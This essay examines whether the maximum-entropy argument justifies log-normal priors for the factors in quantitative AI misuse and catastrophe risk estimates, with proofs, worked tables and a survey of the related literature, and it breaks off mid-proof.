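# Log-normal priors and the maximum-entropy argument in AI catastrophe estimates

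## Uncertain factors in AI risk estimates and the case for a log-normal default

A quantitative estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence usually multiplies several poorly known numbers, such as how many people will try to misuse a system, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does. Analysts therefore often give each number a probability distribution instead of a single value, and their choice of distribution can change the answer a great deal. A common choice is the log-normal, which spreads probability over orders of magnitude and has a long tail of high values. One argument for it comes from information theory. The log-normal has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given average and spread of the quantity's logarithm, and so, the argument goes, it adds the fewest assumptions. If the log-normal is the right choice, expected harm is higher than an analyst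 would calculate from middle-of-the-range guesses, sometimes much higher, and a good part of the difference comes from outcomes the analyst considers improbable.

### Risk as a product

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call expected risk the most straightforward reading. Expected risk is the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. For example, a 30% chance of losing 1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 300, although 300 is not one of the possible outcomes. They doubt that this reading suits the Act, since it can make a very severe harm seem mild if its probability is tiny. The log-normal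 argument nonetheless concerns expected harm.

Analysts estimate risk by breaking the harm into a chain of events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the whole chain completes and by the harm that follows. A companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. Each positive quantity in the product is called a *factor*.

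Suppose that 10 groups each make 2 attempts a year at some AI-assisted attack, that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and that a success kills 500 people. The estimate is

10 × 2 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 deaths a year.

The chance of success has to be per attempt, because the product already includes the number of attempts. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can look improbable or probable depending on which event is counted. In the invented example above, a 1% chance of success per attempt means about an 18% chance of at least one success in a year of 20 attempts.

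### What a log-normal looks like in numbers

The figure of 20 attempts is uncertain. An analyst might be 90% confident that the true number lies between 2 and 200, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Then 2 is the 5th percentile and 200 is the 95th. The *interval ratio* is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th, which here is 100. The median is the 50th percentile, so the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

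These two percentiles do not settle the rest of the distribution. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its natural logarithm follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The bell curve is symmetrical in addition and subtraction, and the log-normal is symmetrical in multiplication and division: a value of half the median or less is exactly as probable as a value of twice the median or more. Two numbers fix the whole curve. They are the *log-mean* μ and the *log-spread* σ, the mean and the standard deviation of the quantity's logarithm. For an interval of 2 to 200, μ is about 3.0 (the logarithm of 20) and σ about 1.4, which gives these values:

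| Percentile | 5th | 25th | 50th (median) | 75th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 | 8 | 20 | 51 | 200 | 519 |

The mean of this distribution is 53 attempts, more than two and a half times the median, because a few very large possible values raise the mean but barely affect the median. An analyst who adopts this distribution expects 53 attempts on average but is about 76% confident that the true number is lower. If the chance of success stays at 1% and the deaths per success stay at 500, the median estimate is still 100 deaths a year, and the expected number is 266.

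### Variability and ignorance

An interval of 2 to 200 attempts per year can describe two kinds of uncertainty. The number of attempts might vary within that range from year to year, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the long-run rate might be fixed but unknown to the analyst, which is epistemic uncertainty. A longer record of attacks would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric.

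The uncertainty in AI risk estimates comes mostly from lack of knowledge. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, describes "parameter uncertainty" as being unsure of the numerical values of a model's inputs. Murray and colleagues, who also use language models as stand-in experts, instruct the models to give a 90% interval for their confidence in the estimate, not for the variance within a population. The prompts in *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of how well language models reason under uncertainty, contain nearly the same instruction. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an interval around an average leaves out how much single events differ, so the method probably understates the total harm when a few enormous events cause most of it.

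A *prior* is a probability distribution that someone adopts for an unknown quantity before considering the evidence at issue. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a prior is useful because some of the most serious harms, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, are so rare or so far beyond existing data that nobody can measure how often they happen. A strict frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may assign zero to an event missing from the record. A Bayesian starts with a prior over the unknown probability and ends with a figure above zero. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior, so the analyst should explain where its shape came from.

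The entropy argument offers such an account, and it concerns ignorance. A record of past losses that looks log-normal is evidence about variability, so it does not directly support a log-normal prior for an unknown average.

### Entropy and the argument from it

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Over a finite list of possibilities, it is zero when one of them is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. For a continuous quantity, whether a distribution is even depends on the scale. For a number between 1 and 10,000, the chance that it is below 100 is 1% if equal steps in the number get equal probability, but 50% if equal steps in its logarithm do. The scale is called the *reference measure*, and entropy is always relative to one.

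Under the *maximum-entropy rule*, proposed by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, the analyst lists the facts that the distribution must satisfy, called *constraints*, and then chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy that satisfies them. *A Versatility Measure for Parametric Risk Models* (2024), a paper on insurance-style loss models, describes this as "spreading the probability density as evenly as possible" within the constraints. The result depends heavily on which constraints are listed. For a positive quantity with a fixed mean, the paper gives the exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. An exponential with a mean of 53 attempts has its 99th percentile at 245, less than half the log-normal's 519. Two analysts can therefore both follow the rule, yet the one who claims to know a factor's mean gets a much thinner tail than the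 one who claims to know the mean and spread of its logarithm.

For a log-normal prior, the argument runs as follows:

1. The factor is a positive quantity.
2. The analyst knows its log-mean μ and its log-spread σ, and nothing else that bears on its distribution.
3. One should adopt the distribution of greatest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints.
4. Among all distributions with that log-mean and log-spread, the log-normal has the greatest entropy (a theorem). Therefore the prior for the factor should be log-normal.
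5. The mean of a log-normal is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Therefore, if the factors are independent, expected harm exceeds the product of the median factors by a multiple that the analyst can calculate.

This argument is reconstructed from separate literatures, and no single text appears to state all of it for AI catastrophe. The pattern of steps 2 to 4 is easy to find elsewhere. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023), a paper on automated planning, applies it to the normal distribution. According to the paper, if one believes that a variable ranges over all the real numbers and has a finite mean and variance, the maximum-entropy principle says one *must* model it as normal, and any other choice adds further assumptions. The same reasoning applied to the logarithm of a factor gives a log-normal distribution for the factor. The paper's wording is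 slightly too loose, because the principle requires the actual values of the mean and variance. If they are only known to be finite, there is no maximum, since for any normal distribution there is a wider one with more entropy.

This makes the argument depend heavily on step 2. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, an introduction for physicists, says it is "very difficult, if not impossible at all" for a practitioner to know a mean and a variance and nothing more. Knowing the mean and variance of a logarithm seems stranger still, since few people have a view about, for example, the standard deviation of the log of the number of attackers.

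Step 1 is mostly harmless, but it excludes zero. If a route to catastrophe is impossible, its chance of success is exactly 0, and a log-normal gives no probability to that value. The independence in step 5 is also a substantive assumption. Murray and colleagues say that more actors might try an attack if it were more likely to succeed, and that their models do not yet measure this link.

### The log-normal as a working default

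Many people already use log-normals without relying on the maximum-entropy argument. Squiggle, a small programming language for rough probabilistic estimates, was built by the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and is popular among effective altruists, who are more concerned than most people about AI catastrophe. A user who writes "2 to 200" gets a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability between those two numbers. (An interval that crosses zero gets a normal distribution, since a log-normal covers only positive values.) The *Squiggle Functions Reference*, an early version of the documentation, explains the shortcut by saying that log-normals are common in practice, and does not mention entropy.

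The launch post, *Squiggle early access*, estimates the number of piano tuners in New York as a worked example. It multiplies the city's population (8.1 to 8.4 million) by the proportion of people with pianos (0.002 to 0.01) and divides by the number of pianos per tuner (2,000 to 50,000). With a log-normal for each interval, the median is about 3.7 tuners and the mean is about 6.7. The gap between those two figures depends on the log-normal assumption, even though the user never types the word "log-normal". The developers warn that the tool is for approximation and that users should check critical numbers in other software.

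The post *What is estimational programming* shows what the shortcut does by setting one line of Squiggle beside 15 lines of Python. The Python code calculates σ, the log-spread, by taking the logarithms of the two percentiles and dividing the distance between them by about 3.29, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a standard bell curve. For the interval from 2 to 200, σ is 4.61 ÷ 3.29, or 1.40. This reverses the order of the maximum-entropy argument. The user supplies two percentiles, the software assumes a log-normal shape, and the code calculates the log-spread from both. With the same two percentiles, a Student's t curve with three degrees of freedom on the log scale, which has heavier tails, would give a log-spread of 1.69. Taking μ and σ from a Squiggle model and then using maximum entropy to justify the log-normal is therefore circular.

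Other sources give practical reasons for using a log-normal. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, guidance for people who build health simulations, suggests that a log-normal may suit any positive, unbounded quantity, such as a rate or relative risk. *Log-Normal Distribution*, from the makers of the commercial simulator GoldSim, recommends it for physical quantities that cannot be negative and that skew towards high values, and notes that it is often used when uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The *OpenEstimate* prompts suggest it for strictly positive variables such as prices, sizes and counts.

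Multiplication is perhaps the most persuasive of these reasons for risk estimates. The product of independent log-normals is also log-normal, and its log-mean and squared log-spread are the sums of theirs. Division works the same way, except that one log-mean is subtracted from the other. *Simple Squiggle*, a cut-down version of the language, handles only multiplication and division of numbers and log-normals, which is enough for the piano tuners or for a chain of attackers, attempts and deaths. Some users also claim that the quantity itself arises as the product of many independent influences. Its logarithm would then be a sum of many terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. This is a good reason to use a log-normal when the claim is true, but the claim is a factual one, and the maximum-entropy argument does not rely on it.

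None of these reasons singles out the log-normal, which the entropy argument is meant to do. Many other distributions, including the exponential, are also positive and skewed. Ease of multiplication is a computational convenience that mattered more before computers could quickly simulate other distributions. Murray and colleagues mention the log-normal as an option for costs but use distributions with upper and lower limits throughout, partly to rule out impossible values.

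People also use the log-normal out of habit for quantities that have an upper limit as well as being positive. The variable in the Python example is a "transfer efficiency" between 0.75 and 0.9, presumably the share of a donation that reaches its recipients, and a share cannot exceed 1. The fitted log-normal puts only about 1/5,000 of its probability above that limit, so the error is trivial. But for an attack whose chance of success might be anywhere from 1% to 90%, the same method puts about 4% of the probability on chances above 100%. The *OpenEstimate* prompts recommend a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for proportions and probabilities.

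## What the maximum-entropy theorem proves

Only step 4 of the argument is a theorem. It states that the log-normal has the greatest entropy for a given log-mean and log-spread. The short proof first establishes the result for the normal distribution, then carries it over from the logarithm of a factor to the factor itself.

### The proof for the normal distribution

For a continuous quantity Y with probability density p(y), the *differential entropy* is

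h(Y) = −∫ p(y) ln p(y) dy.

A quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so doubling the width adds ln 2, about 0.69. The entropy is negative when w is less than 1, but this doesn't affect the maximum-entropy rule, which depends only on differences in entropy.

The Book of Statistical Proofs, under *Maximum entropy distribution*, compares the density g of a normal distribution with any other density f that has the same mean μ and variance σ². The steps are:

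1. The average of ln(f/g) under f, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. This follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, which gives ∫ f ln(g/f) ≤ ∫ f (g/f − 1) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.
2. Splitting the logarithm turns this into h(f) ≤ −∫ f ln g.
3. The logarithm of the normal density is −½ ln(2πσ²) − (y − μ)²/2σ². Its average under f depends on f only through the average of (y − μ)², which is σ² by assumption. So −∫ f ln g = ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ ln(2πeσ²).
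4. Putting g in place of f in step 3 gives h(g) = ½ ln(2πeσ²) as well. Therefore h(f) ≤ h(g).

The two are equal only if f and g are the same distribution, because ln t = t − 1 only at t = 1. Step 3 uses the constraints. The log of the normal density is a quadratic, so its average depends only on the mean and variance.

### From the logarithm to the factor

Now let X be a positive factor and apply the result to Y = ln X. A small step dx near the value x covers a distance dx/x on the log scale, so the density of X at x is the density of ln X divided by x. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

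h(X) = h(ln X) + E[ln X],

where E[ln X] is the average of ln X, or the log-mean. Every candidate distribution has the same log-mean, because that is one of the constraints. The last term therefore adds the same amount to every candidate, and whichever distribution wins on the log scale also wins on the ordinary scale. On the log scale the winner is the normal, so for X it is the log-normal, with entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²) + μ.

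The log-normal for 2 to 200 attempts a year has an entropy of 1.76 when measured in equal steps of ln x and 4.75 in equal steps of x. A log-Laplace with the same log-mean and log-spread has entropies of 1.68 and 4.68, which are both lower by 0.07. The logarithm of a log-Laplace variable follows a sharply peaked distribution made of two exponentials back to back.

This answers one standard objection to maximum entropy for continuous quantities, that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Here an analyst who thinks in attempts and one who thinks in orders of magnitude get the same distribution. So does anyone who prefers the square root of x, or 1/x, because changing to any power of x only adds a constant and a multiple of E[ln X] to the entropy, and the log-mean fixes E[ln X]. But the scale ln(1 + x), which someone might reasonably use for a count that could be very small, gives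 a different result. It changes the entropy by a term involving E[ln(1 + X)], which the log-mean and log-spread don't determine, so the maximum-entropy distribution is no longer log-normal.

The answer also depends on having the log-mean as a constraint. If the analyst knows only the mean of X, equal steps in x give an exponential distribution, but with equal steps in ln x, no distribution has the highest entropy. The analyst can always increase the entropy by moving a little probability to smaller values, such as 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.000001 attempts, because the log scale has unlimited room near zero and the mean hardly changes.

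The independence that step 5 needs comes from a similar inequality. The joint entropy of several quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only when they are independent. If an analyst specifies only a log-mean and log-spread for each factor, maximizing entropy therefore gives independent log-normals. This is a weak reason to believe the factors are independent, because not specifying a correlation is different from knowing that it is zero.

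### Other constraints and their winners

The same proof works for many other constraints. Fröhner (1990), in *Applications of the Maximum Entropy Principle in Nuclear Physics*, gives the general solution. If the constraints fix the averages of some functions f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, the density with the greatest entropy is proportional to

exp(−λ₁f₁(x) − λ₂f₂(x) − …),

where the numbers λ take whatever values satisfy the constraints, if any values do. One can often read the winner straight off the constraints. A constraint on the average of x puts x in the exponent, which gives an exponential. A constraint on the average of ln x gives a power of x, and adding one on the average of (ln x)² gives a log-normal.

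The table below applies this to the attempts example. Each row shows the distribution with the greatest entropy given only a few facts about the log-normal for 2 to 200 attempts. In the row for two limits, 2 and 200 are hard limits instead of the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| What the analyst knows | Winner | Reference measure | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean and log-spread | Log-normal | Equal steps in x or ln x | 519 | 53 |
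| Mean | Exponential | Equal steps in x | 245 | 53 |
| Mean and log-mean | Gamma | Equal steps in x or ln x | 313 | 53 |
| Lower and upper limits | Log-uniform | Equal steps in ln x | 191 | 43 |
| Lower limit and log-mean | Pareto | Equal steps in x or ln x | about 81,000 | infinite |
| Log-mean and mean absolute deviation of ln X | Log-Laplace | Equal steps in x or ln x | about 1,580 | infinite |
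| Mean and standard deviation of X | None (a truncated normal if the standard deviation were no larger than the mean) | Equal steps in x | – | – |

When the only constraints are a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 200, the maximum-entropy distribution still depends on the scale used. With equal steps in x, it would be uniform between 2 and 200, with a mean of 101 instead of the 43 that equal steps in log x give.

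The Pareto has a very long tail because the analyst specifies only that there are at least 2 attempts and that the mean of the logarithm of the number of attempts is log 20. Neither constraint directly limits the spread, so maximizing entropy spreads the probability out so far that the mean is infinite.

The log-Laplace row is worse news for the argument. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean, and it measures spread about as naturally as the standard deviation does. For the logarithm of attempts in this example, the standard deviation is 1.40 and the mean absolute deviation is 1.12. An analyst who reports 1.40 gets an expected value of 53 attempts. An analyst who reports 1.12, which describes the very same log-normal, gets an infinite one, because the mean of a log-Laplace is infinite once the mean absolute deviation of its logarithm reaches 1. It is hard to believe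 that anyone's knowledge of AI misuse consists of one of these numbers and not the other. (Percentiles, which people are more likely to have in mind than either, are a different kind of constraint and lead to different shapes again.)

### Knowing the mean and standard deviation of the factor

People sometimes confuse the constraints in the last row of the table with those of the log-normal. In that row, the analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of X itself, not of its logarithm. By the general formula, the density must be proportional to exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x²) on the positive numbers. This is a truncated normal, a bell curve with everything below zero removed and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1.

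Dowson and Wragg (1973), in *Maximum-entropy distributions having prescribed first and second moments*, showed when such a distribution exists. On a finite range there is always exactly one. On the range from zero to infinity there is one only if the average of x² is at most twice the square of the mean, or equivalently, if the standard deviation is no larger than the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, λ₂ is zero and the maximum-entropy distribution is the exponential. For a larger standard deviation, λ₂ would have to be negative, and the density would then grow without limit as x increases, so its total probability could not be 1.

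Wide uncertainty breaks this condition. The standard deviation of a log-normal exceeds its mean once σ is above 0.83, which corresponds to an interval ratio of about 15. In the attempts example, the interval ratio is 100, the mean is 53 and the standard deviation is 132. So for a factor that is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, as many factors in AI risk estimates are, the maximum-entropy rule yields no distribution from the mean and standard deviation alone.

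*Stieltjes and Hamburger Reduced Moment Problem When MaxEnt Solution Does Not Exist* (Novi Inverardi and Tagliani, 2021) shows that candidate distributions can come arbitrarily close to the entropy of the exponential with the same mean, but none reaches it. In the example, that limit is 1 + ln 53, or 4.98, compared with 4.75 for the log-normal. One way to approach it is to start with the exponential, whose standard deviation is only 53, and add a chance of about 1 in 70 million that there are a million attempts. This supplies all the missing variance and raises the mean by less than 0.02. A smaller chance of a larger number of attempts brings the entropy closer to the limit, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

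People get around this by imposing an arbitrary upper limit or by ignoring the standard deviation. Novi Inverardi and Tagliani call these "forced" pseudo-solutions. An arbitrary limit changes the problem, and ignoring the standard deviation discards information that the rule requires the analyst to use. They instead propose a distribution that satisfies the constraints and has entropy within a chosen tolerance of the ceiling, but the distribution changes with the tolerance.

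### The nuclear-data claim

Researchers who work with nuclear data have made a simpler but incorrect claim for the log-normal. Their data libraries list a best value and a standard deviation for quantities that cannot be negative, such as radioactive decay rates, but do not specify the shape of the distribution. According to Smith (2003), in slides for *A Demonstration of the Lognormal Distribution*, Bayesian probability theory recommends a log-normal when only the mean and standard deviation of a positive quantity are known. For the reason just given, the maximum-entropy distribution under those constraints is a truncated normal or does not exist. If the claim were right, it would help the argument for AI risk a good deal, since an analyst would no longer need to know anything about the quantity's logarithm.

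The mistake probably goes back to Fröhner, a physicist at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre. The full report behind Smith's slides credits the mathematics to Jeffreys, Shannon, Jaynes and a 1997 paper by Fröhner, *Assigning uncertainties to scientific data*. Seven years before that paper, in the published lecture that contains the general formula above, Fröhner wrote that for a given mean and variance the maximum-entropy distribution is Gaussian if x can take any value, and log-normal if x runs from zero to infinity. The log-normal claim is true only if the mean and variance are those of ln x. Fröhner's later handbook, published as OECD NEA's *Evaluation and Analysis of Nuclear Resonance Data*, includes the missing step, substituting y = ln x and assuming known moments on the log scale. These are the same constraints as in step 2 of the argument for AI risk. Fröhner seems to have compressed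 this reasoning into one sentence in the lecture and left out the condition.

Smith also gives formulas for converting a mean m and standard deviation s into log-normal parameters: σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2. These are correct for a log-normal, but they cannot supply the constraints of step 2, because other distributions with the same m and s have a different log-mean and log-spread. An analyst who uses the formulas has already assumed a log-normal shape, much as a Squiggle user does when the software converts two percentiles.

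According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Logarithmic normal distribution*, the log-normal is one of the simplest examples of a distribution not determined by its moments. Even someone who knew the average of x, x², x³ and every higher power could not tell whether the distribution was log-normal.

*Choice of positive distribution law for nuclear data* (Lahaye, 2018) tested the claim by comparing the entropies of three positive distributions: the log-normal, a normal cut off at zero, and a truncated normal adjusted to have the required mean and standard deviation after the cut. Without the adjustment, the cut changes both values. (Cutting a normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 raises the mean to 1.29 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.79.) The adjusted version had the greatest entropy as long as the standard deviation was below 80% of the mean. Above that, the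 unadjusted version had the greatest entropy, but it did not satisfy the constraints. The log-normal never had the greatest entropy. When the mean and standard deviation are both 1, its entropy is 0.89, while the exponential's is 1.

Lahaye nonetheless recommends the log-normal for large uncertainties, because it matches the required mean and standard deviation exactly and its most probable value stays above zero, whereas the peak of the adjusted truncated normal falls to zero. These reasons make sense for a physicist who expects a decay rate to be near its measured value, but they have nothing to do with entropy, and the recommendation goes against the entropy comparison.

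Smith's main evidence, which also doesn't rely on entropy, was a simulation. It multiplied a true value of 1 by ten random disturbances, each evenly distributed within a fixed percentage of 1, and repeated this 1,000 times. The results looked log-normal. With disturbances of up to 50%, 695 of the 1,000 results were below 1, and the fitted log-normal implies about 701. This illustrates the multiplicative argument for the log-normal, which doesn't help with a factor whose errors aren't known to multiply in this way.

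Smith, Neudecker and Capote Noy (2017), in *Testing the Goodness of Gaussian and Lognormal Emulators*, treated the log-normal as a convenient approximation whose fit has to be checked. They tested the log-normal and the normal on computed energy spectra of neutrons released in nuclear fission, and neither was adequate over a broad range of energies.

### Factors that are probabilities

The theorem in step 4 compares all distributions on the positive numbers. A chance of success p can't exceed 1, but every log-normal puts some probability above 1, so no log-normal is a candidate distribution for p.

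One can find the maximum-entropy distribution by working with −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the analyst knows the log-mean and log-spread of p, this is the problem Dowson and Wragg solved. The solution is a truncated normal in ln p, a bell curve with everything above ln p = 0 removed. It exists only if the log-spread is no larger than the distance from the log-mean to zero.

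In the earlier example, an attack's chance of success might be anywhere from 1% to 90%. The log-normal fitted to those percentiles has a log-mean of −2.36 and a log-spread of 1.37. The truncated normal in ln p with the same log-mean and log-spread has a 90% interval of 0.8% to 71% and a mean of 20%, compared with the log-normal's 24%. It gives a 1.4% chance that p is above 90%, but the analyst had said 5%. The analyst knew only the two percentiles, and converting them into a log-mean and log-spread through an inadmissible distribution lost some of that information.

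For other states of belief, no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that an attack would succeed 9 times in 10, but thinks there is a 10% chance that some obstacle reduces this to 1 in 1,000. The log-mean is then −0.79 and the log-spread is 2.04, which is far too large for a maximum-entropy distribution to exist. Such beliefs are ordinary for a step in a chain that either mostly works or mostly doesn't.

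Other caps matter less if they are far above the median. If the median number of deaths per success is 500, the world population of about 8 billion is 16.6 units above it on the natural-log scale. With a log-spread of 1.4, cutting the distribution off there has no visible effect.

As before, fixing the log-mean makes it irrelevant whether the reference measure is equal steps in p or in ln p. The log-odds, or logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is another natural scale for a probability. It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and is symmetric between success and failure. If the analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds, and the reference measure is equal steps in log-odds, the maximum-entropy distribution is the *logit-normal*, whose log-odds follow a normal distribution. Its values never exceed 1, so it looks like the obvious replacement for the log-normal.

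The logit-normal's maximum-entropy property depends on the scale used, unlike the log-normal's. Moving from log-odds to p changes the entropy by E[ln p + ln(1 − p)], and the constraints fix the difference between those two averages but not their sum. For example, suppose the log-odds have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 satisfies both constraints, and no distribution on that interval has more entropy measured over p, but the logit-normal has the most entropy measured over log-odds. The uniform gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that p is below 0.1%, and the logit-normal gives about 1 in 14,000.

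## How the upper tail sets expected harm

Step 5 of the argument relies on the formula for the mean of a log-normal. Its derivation also shows how much of the mean comes from the upper tail.

### The mean and the tail share

The logarithm of the factor, y, has a density proportional to exp(−(y − μ)²/2σ²), and the factor itself is e^y. The mean is the integral of their product, whose exponent is

y − (y − μ)²/2σ² = μ + σ²/2 − (y − μ − σ²)²/2σ².

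The terms μ + σ²/2 don't depend on y. The rest is another bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + σ² instead of μ, and its total probability is 1. So the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is exp(σ²/2) times the median.

Weighting outcomes by their size therefore moves the bell curve up by σ², or σ standard deviations. The 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above μ, so the top 5% of outcomes contribute a fraction Φ(σ − 1.645) of the mean, called their *tail share*. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The tail share of the top 1% is Φ(σ − 2.326).

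| Interval ratio | σ | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Tail share, top 5% | Tail share, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 36% | 17% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 24% | 40% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 9.1 | 15% | 68% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 2.80 | 50 | 8% | 88% | 68% |

Because σ is squared in the formula, each tenfold widening of the interval multiplies the mean by a larger factor than the last, for a given median. Going from 10 to 100 about doubles the mean, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by more than five. At 10,000, half of the mean comes from values more than 2,500 times the median, which together have a probability of about 1 in 390. A simulation with 1,000 random draws would include two or three such values on average, and a run with none would give a mean that is far too low.

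In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines a planner who decides how far from a fault line people may build, at first ignoring any earthquake with a yearly probability below 1%, then below 0.1%, and so on. Under "weak tail dominance", including the rarer earthquakes changes the answer considerably but it eventually settles, whereas under "strong tail dominance" it never does. A log-normal with known σ has at worst weak tail dominance. With an interval ratio of 10,000, ignoring the top 1% of outcomes removes 68% of the mean, ignoring the top 0.1% removes 39%, and ignoring the top 0.001% still removes 7%.

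The mean is also sensitive to the confidence level assigned to the interval. *Making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes an astronomy paper's statement that stars "probably" have 1 to 10 planets each. If "probably" means 90% confidence, the log-normal mean is 4.0 planets, and if it means 68%, the mean is 6.2. That difference is tolerable, but for an interval of 1 to 1,000, the same two confidence levels give means of about 290 and 13,000.

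### Holding the median or the mean fixed

More uncertainty means more expected harm only if the median stays fixed. With a median of 20 attempts a year, widening the interval ratio from 100 to 10,000 raises the mean from 53 to about 1,000. With the mean fixed at 53, the same widening lowers the median from 20 to about 1 and the chance of more than 20 attempts from 50% to 15%.

When the mean is fixed, even the 95th percentile rises and then falls as uncertainty grows. For a mean of 53, it is 132 attempts at an interval ratio of 10, 200 at 100, 186 at 1,000 and 106 at 10,000. Beyond a certain point, rare but very large values contribute so much to the mean that the rest of the distribution has to shift lower to keep it fixed. *Making better estimates with scarce information* gives a rough example, an estimate of alien civilizations in which the expected number of neighbours is 4,700 but the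 chance of having none is between 25% and 50%.

Whether to hold the median or the mean fixed depends on where the central figure came from. If an expert gives 20 as a median, widening the log-normal around it raises expected harm. If the figure is a long-run average, such as total losses divided by years, it estimates the mean, so widening the distribution leaves expected harm unchanged. A "best guess" could be either. At an interval ratio of 10,000, confusing the two changes expected harm by a factor of 50, so the interviewer has to ask which one the expert means.

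### Products and correlation

The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, whatever the shape of their distributions. *Making better estimates with scarce information* states this rule for normal and log-normal variables without mentioning independence, which is the condition that matters.

If four independent log-normal factors each have an interval ratio of 10, their product has an interval ratio of 100. Multiplying the four 5th percentiles together, and likewise the four 95th percentiles, would give a ratio of 10,000, which is too wide because all four factors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. The product's mean is 1.28⁴, or about 2.7, times its median.

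The mean is higher relative to the median if the factors tend to be high together. When the logarithms are jointly normal, each pair of factors multiplies the mean of the product by exp(ρσ₁σ₂), where ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. With four factors, there are six pairs, and setting ρ to 0.5 for all of them raises the mean from 2.7 to 11.6 times the median, the interval ratio from 100 to about 1,450, and the tail share of the top 5% from 40% to 72%. Correlation has a larger effect in longer chains because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of factors. With eight such factors, the mean is 7 times the median if they are independent and about 6,800 times if ρ is 0.5.

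A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AI misuse. A more capable system could attract more attackers, make each attempt more likely to succeed and increase the damage from each success, so an analyst who has underestimated capability has probably underestimated all three. For a long chain, omitting the correlations can matter more than choosing between a log-normal and another distribution.

Dividing by the mean of an uncertain quantity causes a different error. The average of 1/Y is larger than 1 divided by the average of Y, by a factor of exp(σ²) if Y is log-normal. Dividing by the mean therefore gives an answer 39% too low when Y has an interval ratio of 10, and 86% too low when the ratio is 100. In the forum post's estimate of habitable planets in the galaxy, this error gives 100 million instead of 3.5 billion.

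### Caps

The upper tail in these calculations includes probabilities above 1, which are impossible. For example, if a chance of success has a median of 0.01 and an interval ratio of 1,000, its 90% interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.32. The log-normal puts only 1.4% of its probability above 1, but those values supply 46% of the mean of 0.091.

In a comment on *Making better estimates with scarce information*, Vasco Grilo mentions two ways to handle a log-normal whose tail extends above the cap. Setting every value above the cap to the cap lowers the mean here to 0.063. Discarding those values and rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 1 gives 0.049. The gap between the uncapped and capped means widens with more uncertainty. At an interval ratio of 10,000 and the same median, the uncapped mean is 0.50, and setting values above 1 to 1 reduces it to 0.11.

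For deaths, the cap is the world population, about 8 billion. Suppose an analyst's median estimate of deaths in an AI catastrophe is 10 million, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 1 billion. The uncapped mean is 504 million. Setting values above 8 billion to 8 billion reduces the mean to 239 million, and discarding them reduces it to 173 million.

The last two figures differ mostly because they treat human extinction differently. The log-normal puts 0.85% of its probability above 8 billion deaths. Capping those values at 8 billion implies a 0.85% chance that everyone dies, which accounts for 68 million of the 239 million expected deaths. Discarding them gives extinction zero probability. An analyst ought to choose between these methods based on a view about extinction, but in practice the choice may well depend on which function the software offers.

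The cap must also apply to total deaths, because the number of attacks and the deaths per attack can each stay within reasonable limits while their product exceeds the number of people alive.

### What the log-mean and log-spread leave open

All of these means depend on the log-normal shape. In step 2 of the entropy argument, the analyst is assumed to know only the log-mean μ and the log-spread. Without the log-normal shape, those two values allow the expected value to be anything above exp(μ), including infinity.

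To prove this, choose a number q between 0 and 1 and consider a distribution with just two possible values:

- ln X = μ + σ√(q/(1 − q)), with probability 1 − q
- ln X = μ − σ√((1 − q)/q), with probability q

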